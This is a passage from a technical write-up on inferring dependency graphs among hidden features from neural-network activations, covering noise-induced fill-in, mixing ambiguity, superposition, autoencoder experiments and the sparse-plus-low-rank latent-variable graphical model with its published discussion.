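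0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/12,

and each of the two has variance 1.5 − 0.25/1.5 = 4/3. Their partial correlation is (1/12)/(4/3) = 1/16, so the neuron graph has an edge between the ends of the chain. Neuron B is only a noisy measurement of feature B, and holding it fixed removes only part of the dependence that passes through the feature. The partial correlations of the true links meanwhile fall from 0.45 to 0.30.

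Noise acts like partial hiding. Zahin, Anguluri and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Model Selection of Gaussian Graphical Models*, consider noise on a single variable j and show that it subtracts a multiple of K eⱼeⱼᵀ K from the precision matrix K, where eⱼ is the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. For noise of variance s, the correction to the entry for i and k is

KᵢⱼKⱼₖ × s / (1 + sKⱼⱼ).

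As s grows, this approaches KᵢⱼKⱼₖ/Kⱼⱼ, the fill-in from dropping variable j. In the chain, noise of variance 0.5 on B alone gives about 45% of that fill-in. When every variable is noisy, fill-in extends beyond neighbours of neighbours and can join any two variables that a path connects. With very heavy noise, the entries of the precision matrix become proportional to the plain covariances and no longer separate direct links from indirect ones.

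An analyst who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting, which recovers the chain exactly. If the noise variance is unknown, the graph can be ambiguous even without mixing. For example, the covariance matrix of the three noisy neurons also fits the chain B – A – C if feature A has variance 0.25 and noise of variance 1.25, while B and C have variance 1.5 and no noise.

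Zahin and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable when the noise variances are unknown and may differ. A variable with only one neighbour can swap positions with that neighbour, as A and B do here. The edges are also undetermined inside any group of three or more variables that stays connected when any one of them is removed. Their algorithm recovers what can still be determined, mainly which variables belong to each such group and how the groups connect.

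### When the features are rotated

Now let two neurons each carry a blend of two features. The features are independent, with variances 1 and 0.2, and W rotates them by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each neuron has variance (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and their covariance is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The neurons correlate at 0.67 and share an edge, although the features do not. This happens even though there is no noise, the feature directions are perpendicular, and the rotation loses no information.

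The neurons' correlation is the difference between the feature variances divided by their sum. If both features had variance 1, the neurons would be uncorrelated. The edge between the neurons depends on how unequal the features' variances are, which is unrelated to whether the features depend on each other. The rotation can also hide a true edge, since two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.67 produce two independent neurons.

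With as many neurons as features, an invertible W and no noise, the precision matrix of the neurons is (W⁻¹)ᵀΘW⁻¹. An analyst who knows W can recover Θ, including its zeros, by multiplying this matrix by Wᵀ on the left and W on the right, so mixing alone does not destroy the feature graph in this case. But an analyst of a neural network has to learn W from the same activations.

### Every feature graph fits the same covariance

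If W is unknown, the covariance matrix of the activations gives no information about the feature graph, because independent features with a different W can produce the same matrix.

1. Let Θ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Θ, and define new features u = Θ^½z. Their covariance matrix is Θ^½Θ⁻¹Θ^½ = I, so they are independent and their graph is empty.
2. Define a new mixing matrix W′ = WΘ^−½. Then W′u = WΘ^−½Θ^½z = Wz, so the new features and directions produce the same activations on every input.
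3. The activation covariance is W′W′ᵀ + σ²I = WΘ⁻¹Wᵀ + σ²I, exactly as before.

The same method can produce any graph. For any other precision matrix Θ′ on the same number of features, let M = Θ^−½Θ′^½. The features M⁻¹z have precision matrix Θ′, and mixing them with WM gives the same activations. **The activation covariance is therefore compatible with every feature graph, including the empty and complete graphs.** More data can't help, because the ambiguity remains even when the covariance is known exactly. If the features are Gaussian, no other statistic can help either, because the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution.

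Requiring every feature direction to have length one doesn't remove the ambiguity. An analyst can always rescale a direction to length one and scale its feature to compensate, and this doesn't change which entries of the features' precision matrix are zero.

This algebra is well known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it to show that activations alone do not determine a dictionary of feature directions, since any invertible matrix turns one dictionary and set of features into another with the same activations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the equivalent point about graphical models, where any invertible transformation of the hidden variables leaves the distribution of the recorded variables unchanged. So they try to estimate the hidden variables' combined effect without estimating the links among them.

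A covariance matrix for two neurons, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, has at least these three explanations:

| Feature directions | Features | Edge between the features |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), perpendicular | variance 1 each, correlation 0.6 | yes |
| (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), cosine 0.6 | variance 1 each, independent | no |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), perpendicular | variances 1.6 and 0.4, independent | no |

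The first two rows show the substitution used in the proof. A correlation of 0.6 between features with perpendicular directions has the same effect on the activations as an overlap of 0.6 between the directions of independent features. The third row shows what principal component analysis (PCA) would return. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, starting with the direction of largest variance, so the features it returns are always uncorrelated.

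The proof allows for methods that assume something about W or Θ, or that use non-Gaussian features and statistics beyond the covariance. But it rules out the common shortcut of choosing a set of directions that explains the variance well and then treating the dependence among the resulting features as a finding.

### How overlapping directions create dependence

So far the analyst has worked with neurons. The usual next step is to infer the features from the activations, and this brings in the bottom-right block of the joint precision matrix. Conditioning on some Gaussian variables means deleting their rows and columns from the precision matrix, so the features given x have precision matrix

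Θ + WᵀW/σ².

The entry of WᵀW for two features is the dot product of their directions. Two features with overlapping directions are therefore dependent given x even when Θ has no edge between them.

Take two independent features of variance 1, with directions of length one whose cosine is 0.5, and noise of variance 0.1. The precision matrix of the features given x is

```
    1 + 1/0.1      0.5/0.1            11     5
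                                =
     0.5/0.1      1 + 1/0.1            5    11
```

and their partial correlation is −5/11, or about −0.45. Both features contribute to the part of x that lies along their shared direction. Once x is fixed, a larger contribution from one implies a smaller contribution from the other. The brioche example had the same structure.

This negative dependence describes the uncertainty that remains about one input. Across many inputs, the estimated values are positively dependent. The best estimate of each feature is its mean given x, and the total covariance of two features equals the covariance of their estimates plus the average covariance that remains given x. Here the total is zero and the remaining covariance is −5/96, or about −0.05, so the estimates have a covariance of about +0.05. Each estimate has a variance of about 0.89, so their correlation is about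 +0.06. With enough inputs, an analyst working from these estimates would find an edge between two independent features.

Other ways of estimating the same two features give different results. Projecting x onto each direction mixes part of each feature into the other's estimate, and the two projections here correlate at 0.78. Inverting W exactly gives estimates that correlate at −0.06, because the inversion subtracts the overlap and adds some of the noise to the two estimates with opposite signs. The same independent features give a strong positive edge, a weak positive one or a weak negative one, depending on the decoder.

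When hidden variables are marginalised out, the Schur complement subtracts a term with no negative eigenvalues from the precision matrix, while conditioning on mixtures adds such a term. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) studies data in which both happen, so the precision matrix is a sparse part plus a low-rank part with eigenvalues of both signs. Under its model, the low-rank part has a negative eigenvalue for each direction in which marginalisation dominates and a positive one for each direction in which conditioning does. Both could happen in a network analysis that is missing some features and uses only inputs on which some neuron takes similar values.

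### More features than dimensions

When the feature directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features, the false dependence among the best estimates fades as the noise shrinks, because the estimates approach the true values. With superposition, the false dependence can persist even without noise.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three independent features of variance 1, with directions 120 degrees apart. The three directions sum to zero, so increasing all three features by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. The best linear estimate of each feature is its true value minus the average of the three. Any two of these estimates correlate at −0.5, even though the features are independent and the analyst knows W exactly. The three estimates always sum to zero, so each is an exact function of the other two. Their covariance matrix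 therefore has no inverse, and their partial correlations are undefined. The covariance matrix is singular in this way whenever an analyst computes more linear estimates than there are dimensions, which is one reason to use a nonlinear decoder and assume sparsity.

Even when W is known, the activations may not determine the true covariance of the features. If we add the same random number, with variance 1, to all three independent features, each pair has a correlation of 0.5 and their graph becomes a triangle. The activations stay the same because the shared number cancels.

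The layer of Gemma 2 2B on which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs has 2,304 dimensions, so its activation covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries. If the layer had 73,728 features, one for each SAE latent, their covariance matrix would have about 2.7 billion. Without further assumptions, the activation covariance would leave most of the feature covariance undetermined.

A sparse graph is one such assumption. With ten edges per feature, the precision matrix would have only about 440,000 unknown entries, fewer than the activation covariance supplies. In *Structure Learning in Graphical Models from Indirect Observations*, Zhang, Abdi and Fekri (2022) prove that this sparsity can be used if W is known. Their method estimates the feature covariance by applying Wᵀ and W to the measurement covariance, sets the diagonal to 1, and runs the graphical lasso on the result. For d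 features, it can recover the correct graph from measurements with on the order of d^0.8 dimensions, using fewer samples than features.

This guarantee relies on conditions that a network may not meet: the entries of W are independent random numbers, the features are Gaussian with variance 1, and the true edges are not too weak. The variance condition alone would settle the three-feature example, because adding the shared number raises each variance to 2. The theorem may also require more dimensions than a real layer has. For 73,728 features, d^0.8 is about 7,800, more than three times the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma layer, though this comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. Finally, someone analyzing a network doesn't know W, so the ambiguity shown in the proof applies again.

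### An autoencoder that learns the feature covariance

One response is to learn W and the feature covariance together. *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2025) looks for blocks of similar directions in language models. It is part of a series of forum posts on building feature geometry into SAEs, and the first experiment in the series tested the idea on artificial data with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latents for each input, and training keeps these distributions close to a prior, a distribution that describes the latents over all inputs.

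The experiment used a linear decoder, x = Wz + noise, with a Gaussian prior on the latents z. The prior had either independent latents of equal variance or a full covariance matrix that the model learned, whose inverse would in principle give a feature graph. The researchers generated 10,000 points for each of six types of Gaussian features, including a pair with directions at 45 degrees, a group of three with correlations of 0.8, and a set with a random covariance matrix. They then trained models with 32 latents.

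The VAE's reconstruction error was 22% to 33% lower than an ordinary SAE's across all six cases. On the three correlated features, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the VAE and 0.025 for the SAE. The researchers took the lower error as a sign that a suitable prior can restore the true features.

Reconstruction error cannot support that conclusion. The proof above replaced correlated features with independent ones that had different directions, without changing the activations on any input. A model can therefore reconstruct the data perfectly with the wrong features and the wrong graph. The researchers knew the true covariance matrix behind each dataset but did not publish a comparison with the learned one.

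The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of structured priors. The published tables have a single VAE column, so they don't show how much the learned covariance improved on the independent prior. The VAE also used more latents than the SAE in every case, for instance 14 rather than 10 on the correlated group, which usually lowers the error by itself. One case supposedly had three features that all correlated at −0.8 with each other, which is impossible because three variables can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.5.

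There is also reason to doubt that the learned graph would have been correct, because the encoder treated the latents as independent of each other given x. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) shows that if the prior looks the same in every direction, rotating the latents does not change the fit to the data, and it changes the training objective only because of the encoder's independence assumption. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that the decoder directions of the best linear VAE of this kind are scaled principal components. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) derives the same result from the covariance of the latents given x, which is (I + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹ when the prior is independent. This matrix is diagonal only if the decoder directions are perpendicular. So with an independent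 prior, the model learns the solution in the third row of the table above, whatever the true features are.

A learned prior makes the solution arbitrary again. Θ + WᵀW/σ² must now be diagonal, and the model can achieve this with overlapping decoder directions by setting each off-diagonal entry of Θ to −wᵢ·wⱼ/σ². If the latents are scaled so that the diagonal entries of the sum equal 1, any rotation of one solution is another solution with the same value of the objective. These solutions have different graphs, whose edges reflect only the overlaps between the decoder's directions. The experiment used a small nonlinear encoder, but the ideal encoder for Gaussian data is linear, so the same ambiguity applies.

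Two of the researchers, Baker and Li (2025), later tested variational SAEs on a one-layer language model in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an independent prior, so their results don't bear directly on learned covariances, but they do show that randomly sampling the latents can be a practical obstacle. With sampling on, the best model with the usual penalty explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for a standard TopK SAE. The sampling noise changed which latents were active, and in one trained model, two passes over the same token chose sets that overlapped little more than random sets would. Baker and Li concluded that the method did not improve on existing ones.

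### Similar directions as evidence of dependence

Li and colleagues thought similarity between directions was worth building into a prior. This is reasonable if related features tend to have similar directions, and there is now good evidence that they often do.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with features they could observe. They cut Wikipedia text into 1.6 million training samples and recorded, as a list of zeros and ones, which of 10,000 common words each sample contained. An autoencoder then compressed each list into a few hundred dimensions and reconstructed it. Each word is a known feature with a direction in the compressed space, and the correlations between words are realistic.

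The autoencoder gave similar directions to words that occur together. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters for sports, proper names, verbs and other categories. With 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. The direction for "Christmas" was aligned with the one for "December", so the presence of "December" made the reconstruction of "Christmas" more accurate. The effect was stronger for words connected with the Beatles. The autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it.

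For a purely linear autoencoder, Prieto and colleagues explain the alignment exactly. The best solution makes WᵀW the projection onto the top m principal components of the features, where m is the number of dimensions. The dot product of two directions then reflects how the two features vary together within those components. This is information about ordinary covariance, which includes indirect links, and it also depends on m. The chain A – B – C shows how much:

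| Dimensions | Cosine between A and B (direct link) | Cosine between A and C (no direct link) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The features and their graph are the same in every row. With one dimension, all the features share the same direction. With two, A and C point partly away from each other, although their correlation is positive and their partial correlation is zero. With three, every feature has its own dimension, and the directions carry no information about the graph.

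Prieto and colleagues found a similar dependence on size in their nonlinear models. In an artificial dataset of 12 features with circular correlations, the directions formed a circle when there were fewer than six dimensions, formed opposite pairs between six and ten, and were perpendicular at 12. In the text data, the clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The months lost their circular arrangement at a size where Roman numerals still had theirs. A lack of overlap can therefore mean that the model had enough dimensions to keep the features separate, even if they are strongly dependent.

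Overlap between feature directions is also ambiguous. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. A network may give "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" overlapping directions because they almost never occur together and so rarely interfere. It may also place the days of the week in a shared subspace because their order matters. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes as an open question whether networks mostly filter out interference or use it. Prieto and colleagues found both in the same model.

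Geometry can also appear without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned to represent the cities as a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Neighbouring cities had similar representations, although they appeared together no more often than any other pair.

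A sensible arrangement also doesn't show that the network represents the individual features well. In the bag-of-words model, even words that the model reconstructed poorly formed meaningful clusters, because the model had placed them along directions they shared with related words. A prior based on cosine similarities would treat these words as closely linked, even though the model had kept little information about what distinguishes them.

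## Recovering the graph among recorded variables when a few are hidden

An analyst who has the true values of most variables, and lacks only a few, can sometimes undo the fill-in that the missing ones cause. Chandrasekaran and colleagues abbreviate the Schur complement to

K̃ = S − L.

We write S for K_OO, whose nonzero off-diagonal entries correspond to the true edges among the recorded variables, and L for the correction K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO. The sample covariance matrix, previously called S, is Σ̂ from here on. The analyst can estimate K̃ from data but wants S.

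S is sparse if the full graph is, and L has low rank if few variables are hidden. The analyst can therefore recover the graph if there is only one way to split K̃ into a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix.

### When the split is unique

Sparsity and low rank do not guarantee a unique split. For example, a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so it could belong to either part (Frot, Jostins and McVean, 2015, *Graphical Model Selection for Gaussian Conditional Random Fields*). Chandrasekaran and colleagues rule out such cases with two conditions.

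The first is that each recorded variable has few direct neighbours. Otherwise a dense block of true edges could be mistaken for the effect of a hidden variable. The quantity μ measures this. It is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of any matrix whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value and are zero wherever S is zero. μ is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in a row of S, which is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, plus one for the diagonal entry.

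The second condition is that each hidden variable affects many recorded ones. To first order, the small changes to L that do not raise its rank form a linear space T, the tangent space at L. The measure ξ is the largest entry that a matrix in T can have if its largest eigenvalue is 1 in absolute value. It equals 1 when a hidden variable affects only one recorded variable. With h hidden variables whose effects spread evenly over p recorded ones, it falls to the order of √(h/p).

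The product μξ determines whether a second split can exist close to the true one.

1. Suppose S + D and L + D are another such split, with D small. Their difference is still K̃.
2. S + D has the same zeros as S, so D is zero wherever S is. If the largest entry of D is a and its largest eigenvalue is b, both in absolute value, then b ≤ μa.
3. L + D has the same rank as L, so D lies in T to first order. This gives a ≤ ξb.
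4. Together, b ≤ μξb. If μξ is below 1, b must be zero, and the second split is the same as the first.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the stricter condition μξ < 1/2. Their estimator needs a weight γ between ξ and 1/(2μ), and this condition ensures that one exists. The result is local, meaning that it rules out other splits near the true one but not very different ones.

The condition is easiest to judge when a single hidden variable is linked equally strongly to k recorded ones. ξ is then 2√(k−1)/k, or about 2/√k when k is large.

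| Recorded variables linked to the hidden one | ξ | Direct neighbours each recorded variable may have if μξ < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | condition fails even with none |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 24 |

A hidden variable must be linked to at least 15 recorded variables to meet the condition, even if those have no direct links to one another. The same algebra limits the number of hidden variables to about 7% of the number of recorded ones, or less if the recorded variables have neighbours.

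### The estimator and its guarantee

With a finite sample, Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate both parts at once by minimising

−log det(S − L) + tr((S − L)Σ̂) + λ(γ Σ|Sᵢⱼ| + tr L)

over all S and L for which S − L is positive definite and L has no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms and the penalty on the entries of S, which removes edges, work as in the graphical lasso. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, and penalising it pushes many of those to zero, which lowers the rank. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and γ sets the price of edges relative to hidden variables.

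The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Older methods can get stuck in this way. They fix the number of hidden variables in advance and fit them by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden values and refitting the model.

The consistency theorem gives conditions under which the estimate is right. With γ at the upper end of its allowed range, the number of samples n must be at least of order μ⁴p. Every true edge must have an entry of magnitude at least of order √(p/n), and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of L must exceed a similar threshold that also grows with μ²/ξ. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ᵖ, every entry of the estimated S has the correct sign (positive, negative or zero) and the estimated L has the correct rank. If the number of neighbours stays bounded as p grows, the number of hidden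 variables can grow in proportion to p.

The theorem also requires μξ to be below a stricter limit that depends on the covariance matrix. For a covariance matrix close to the identity, the limit is about 1/54, and a single hidden variable would need more than 11,000 equal links to meet it. Few real datasets could satisfy this, but the experiments suggest that the method works far outside the conditions that the proof covers.

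### Experiments

Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated three models with 36 recorded variables:

- a cycle with two hidden variables and partial correlations of 0.25 along its edges
- the same cycle with three hidden variables
- a 6 × 6 grid with one hidden variable and partial correlations of 0.15

Each hidden variable had links of random strength to a random 80% of the recorded ones. Over 50 trials at each sample size, the program recovered all the signs and the number of hidden variables once it had enough samples. In all three models μξ is above 1.3, so even the weaker uniqueness condition fails. The conditions, though sufficient for recovery, are therefore clearly not necessary.

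The real data were 216 monthly samples of stock returns, from 1990 to 2007, for 84 companies in the S&P 100 index. The program found five hidden variables and 135 edges. A sparse graph with no hidden variables needed 646 edges and fitted the data worse, although it had more parameters (730 rather than 639). Its divergence from the sample distribution was 44.4, compared with 17.7 for the model with hidden variables. The strongest edges joined plausible pairs such as AT&T and Verizon, or the oil-service firms Baker Hughes and Schlumberger. Nobody knows the true graph for stock returns, so this experiment supports the form of the model more than any particular edge.

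### Objections and replies

The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper with six comments and a reply. Several of the comments discuss how many more samples are needed to allow for hidden variables. Wainwright (2012) notes that when nothing is hidden and each variable has at most d neighbours, the nodewise lasso needs only about d log p samples, which can be far fewer than p. Candès and Soltanolkotabi (2012) ask whether the new method would do as well as the graphical lasso when nothing is hidden. The known guarantees suggest it would not, since the number of samples they require scales roughly as d⁴p for the new method and d² log p for the graphical lasso. For 1,000 variables with four neighbours each, and ignoring constants, that is about 256,000 samples against 110.

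The reply, *Rejoinder* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2012), argues that an accurate estimate of L inherently needs at least on the order of p samples, because the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are off by about √(p/n). It accepts that estimating S alone, which is enough to recover the graph, might take fewer. It also suggests that any method that searches such a large class of models may need many samples to rule out hidden variables.

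Ren and Zhou (2012), in *Discussion*, propose finding weaker edges by estimating the precision matrix with a sparse method and deleting its small entries. This can recover true edges as small as the order of √(log p / n). According to the reply, it works only if every entry of L is about as small as the sampling error. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds when p is large, because a hidden variable with many equal links can create only weak fill-in. But the sampling error shrinks as the sample grows and L does not, so the condition eventually fails.

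Meng, Eriksson and Hero (2014), in *Learning Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Models*, later proved error bounds for the same kind of estimator. The bounds hold under milder conditions and can be useful with far fewer samples than variables. They don't replace the guarantee on the graph because they cover only the total error in K̃, and an estimate with a small total error can still contain many false edges.

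Another objection is that an analyst can't check the conditions. Giraud and Tsybakov (2012), in *Discussion*, call μ and ξ inaccessible because they depend on the true S and L. The reply points to simpler quantities that bound them, such as the largest number of neighbours. These are easy to compute from a given pair of matrices, but the analyst doesn't have the true pair. The reply does offer some practical help with choosing γ, noting that the estimated graph and rank tend to stay the same over a range of values, which an analyst can look for.

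Two simulations in the comments give conflicting evidence on whether the method is worth using. Giraud and Tsybakov generated random sparse graphs on 30 variables, hid three of the variables and took 30 samples. Adding a low-rank part to the nodewise lasso made no significant difference. Yuan (2012), in *Discussion*, used 198 recorded variables and two hidden ones linked to all the recorded ones. The convex program and an EM method with a fixed number of hidden variables both recovered the graph much better than the graphical lasso, and the EM method did slightly better than the convex program.

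The reply attributes the difference to the hidden variables. Giraud and Tsybakov chose their hidden variables at random from graphs in which most variables have few neighbours, so the hidden ones may also have had few neighbours. This explanation fits the role of ξ, although their sample was also very small.

Giraud and Tsybakov's version fits one combined regression for all variables. According to the reply, hidden variables make this necessary, because low rank is a property of the whole matrix and a procedure that fits each variable separately cannot enforce it. The nodewise lasso that researchers have applied to SAE latents fits each variable separately and has no low-rank part, so any fill-in it detects appears as edges in the estimated graph.

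The most worrying results concern stability. Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012), in *Discussion*, refitted the stock data with an EM method, using the same number of hidden variables as the original fit. Their graph had 136 edges and shared only 77 with the original graph, which had 135, though the three strongest pairs were the same. They then repeated the EM fit on 2,000 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the data. Only 28 edges appeared in more than half of these fits, and 25 of those were in the original graph. This check therefore gives little support to about four-fifths of the original edges, although Lauritzen and Meinshausen did not run it on the convex program itself.

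*Robust Identification of "Sparse Plus Low-rank" Graphical Models* (Ciccone, Ferrante and Zorzi, 2019) reports a similar fragility in simulated data with 20 recorded variables and four hidden ones (an L of rank 4). Given the true covariance matrix, the standard method found the right number of edges and hidden variables. Given a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 samples, it lost the structure completely. This was a hard case, because four hidden variables for 20 recorded ones is far more than the 7% limit allows. The paper proposes searching for the simplest split among all covariance matrices within the sampling error of the estimate.

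### Adding knowledge about the hidden variables

Wainwright suggested that the method might need fewer samples if L had more structure, for example if each hidden variable were linked to only some of the recorded ones. The reply sketched a penalty for this case, and Vinyes and Obozinski (2018) developed one in *Learning the effect of latent variables in Gaussian Graphical models*. They build L as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each hidden variable, each with nonzero entries for at most k recorded variables. The analyst has to supply k. One step of the fitting is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate it.

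In return, the method can recover which recorded variables each hidden one affects, as well as the graph among the recorded variables. The proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent given the recorded ones, that they act on separate groups of exactly k variables, and that the links within a group have similar strengths. It also requires

k₀ ≤ √k / 7,

where k₀ is the largest number of nonzero entries in a row of S. Since every row has a nonzero diagonal entry, k₀ is at least 1 and each group needs at least 49 members. If each recorded variable has six direct neighbours, each group needs about 2,400. "Limited" groups in this theory are still large, because a hidden variable must create many more links for each member of its group than the member has directly.

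Frot and colleagues instead use measured inputs, such as a person's DNA variants. Their method conditions on these inputs while it estimates the graph among outputs, such as the levels of chemicals in the blood. Hidden variables may affect the outputs directly or pass on the effect of the inputs. The guarantee resembles the original one, and the inputs can have any distribution. In a study of language models, an analyst could use known properties of the text, such as its language or source, as inputs. The low-rank part would then no longer have to account for any broad variable that the analyst can label.

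### What the method recovers

When the original method succeeds, it recovers the rank of L and the graph among the recorded variables conditional on the hidden ones. The rank equals the number of hidden variables if their links to the recorded variables are linearly independent. Two hidden variables linked to the same recorded variables in the same proportions count as one.

The method does not recover the graph among the hidden variables. Take any invertible matrix B with one row and column per hidden variable, and replace

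K_HH by B K_HH Bᵀ and K_OH by K_OH Bᵀ.

The low-rank term becomes

K_OH Bᵀ (B K_HH Bᵀ)⁻¹ B K_HO = K_OH Bᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹ K_HH⁻¹ B⁻¹ B K_HO = K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO,

which is L again. S has not changed either, so the recorded variables have exactly the same distribution. A suitable B can turn K_HH into any positive definite matrix, including the identity, so any graph among the hidden variables fits the data equally well.

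The replacement also changes K_OH, and with it the set of recorded variables that each hidden variable affects. Only the combined effect of the hidden variables is determined, not how it divides among them, so the five in the stock data need not correspond to anything like the oil price or interest rates. Vinyes and Obozinski can separate the individual effects only because they assume that the hidden variables have no edges among them and that each has a limited group of links.

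### A missing topic and a missing parent

Suppose the recorded variables are SAE latents, and assume for now that each latent matches one true feature and that all the features are Gaussian. Any features the SAE missed act as hidden variables. Whether the method can separate their effect from real edges depends on how many latents they are connected to.

A missing broad topic, such as "the text is about medicine", might have similar links to 1,000 latents. ξ is then 0.063, and μξ stays below 1/2 if each latent has at most six direct neighbours. The fill-in joins about half a million pairs of latents, each with a partial correlation below about 0.001. Together, these small entries correspond to a single eigenvalue of L, which can be close to 1 if the full precision matrix has 1s on its diagonal. The split can therefore detect the topic from all the pairs together, even when no single pair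 would reveal it. It can also keep weak true edges that a simple cut-off would delete.

Suppose the SAE has latents for five dog breeds but none for "dog". Leaving out the parent links every pair of breeds, which adds ten edges with partial correlations of up to 0.25. Either a hidden variable or ten real edges would explain this block exactly. With unlimited data, the program returns whichever split of K̃ has the smaller penalty, γ Σ|Sᵢⱼ| + tr L. Assume that the breeds have no direct links and that each of the ten added entries is −a.

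1. If the parent stays in L, the block adds five diagonal entries of a to the trace. The penalty is 5a.
2. If the block moves into S, it adds 20 off-diagonal entries of size a and lowers five diagonal entries by a. The penalty is (20 − 5)γa = 15γa.
3. To separate the medical topic, γ must lie between 0.063 and about 0.071. At γ = 0.07 the second penalty is 1.05a, so the program reports ten edges and no parent.

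For the medical topic, the same comparison gives a penalty of 1,000a for a hidden variable and about 70,000a for edges, so the program reports a hidden variable. The two penalties are equal for a group of 2 + 1/γ latents, about 16 here. A larger γ would move some smaller groups into L, but it could also make the program report real clusters of edges as hidden variables.

This is a serious limitation for feature graphs, because small groups produce the strongest fill-in. The method removes the many weak false edges from a missing topic but keeps the few strong ones from a missing parent. Wainwright describes the underlying ambiguity. If a vector z has few nonzero entries, the matrix zzᵀ is both sparse and low-rank, so an analyst can put it in either the sparse or the low-rank part. He argues that small ambiguous terms need not matter if approximate recovery is enough. But with a missing parent,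 the ambiguous term can be as large as a true edge. The extension by Vinyes and Obozinski doesn't provide a guarantee either, since five is far below its minimum of 49.

If an SAE misses thousands of such parents, L has a rank in the thousands and only a few nonzero entries in each row. L is then sparse, so the method would attribute most of it to direct links.

The number of variables is also a practical obstacle. For 73,728 latents with six neighbours each, μ⁴p is about 180 million. An analyst could collect that many tokens, but according to the reply, the solvers of 2012 could handle only several thousand variables.

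### Neurons as recorded variables

An analyst could also try the method on raw activations, with the neurons as recorded variables and all the features as hidden ones. In the joint precision matrix of neurons and features derived earlier, the block for the neurons is I/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. S is therefore diagonal, which is as sparse as possible, and μ is 1. Marginalising the features subtracts L, which has the same rank as W.

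With superposition, the feature directions can span the whole activation space. L then has full rank, which violates the requirement of few hidden variables. Every small change to L leaves its rank the same, ξ is 1, and the split K̃ = S − L is not unique. For any s above the largest eigenvalue of K̃, S = sI and L = sI − K̃ form a valid split, so the true value s = 1/σ² is one of infinitely many solutions.

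The method has more information to use when there is no superposition. For the 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma 2 2B, the condition μξ < 1/2 allows at most about 154 features, while the SAEs trained on that layer have 73,728 latents. This limit is conservative when all neurons have the same noise variance σ². In that case, as long as there are fewer features than neurons, some eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix equal σ² exactly, and an analyst can count the features by counting the eigenvalues above σ².

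Even then, the recovered graph among the neurons has no edges. The features are now the hidden variables, and choosing a different matrix B can change their graph arbitrarily. Recovering the features' graph requires assumptions about the features.

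## Recovering the graph among features that are all hidden

The covariance of the activations fits every possible feature graph, so an analyst who has only activations needs more information. In theory, several sources are enough: restrictions on which neurons a feature can affect, comparisons between contexts, and the order of the tokens in a text.

### Repeated measurements of each feature

Psychologists cannot observe traits such as anxiety directly, so they write questionnaires in which several items measure each trait. The standard model is x = Wz + noise, where x is the answers and the hidden variables z are the traits. Psychologists design each item to measure a particular trait, so most entries of W are set to zero in advance. An anxiety item, for example, is meant to respond only to anxiety.

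In *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016) use this model to estimate a conditional-independence graph among the traits, which they call a latent network. They write the covariance matrix of the traits as Δ(I − Ω)⁻¹Δ, where Ω contains the partial correlations and the diagonal matrix Δ sets the scales. They then search for an Ω that has few nonzero entries and still fits the data. Psychologists more often connect traits with arrows, but different arrows can fit equally well. For example, A → B → C and A ← B → C both make A and C independent given B, and both have the undirected graph A – B – C.

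The chain A – B – C from the first section shows why repeated measurements help. Suppose an analyst has two measurements of each feature, and each measurement adds independent noise of variance 0.5.

1. The two measurements of A have only the feature in common. Their covariance is therefore the variance of A, which is 1.
2. Any measurement of A has a covariance of 0.5 with any measurement of B, and of 0.25 with any measurement of C. The noise doesn't affect these numbers.
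3. Together they give the covariance matrix of the features. Its inverse has a zero for A and C, so the analyst recovers the chain.

If each feature has only one measurement, the first step fails and the graph can be ambiguous, as it was for the noisy chain in an earlier section.

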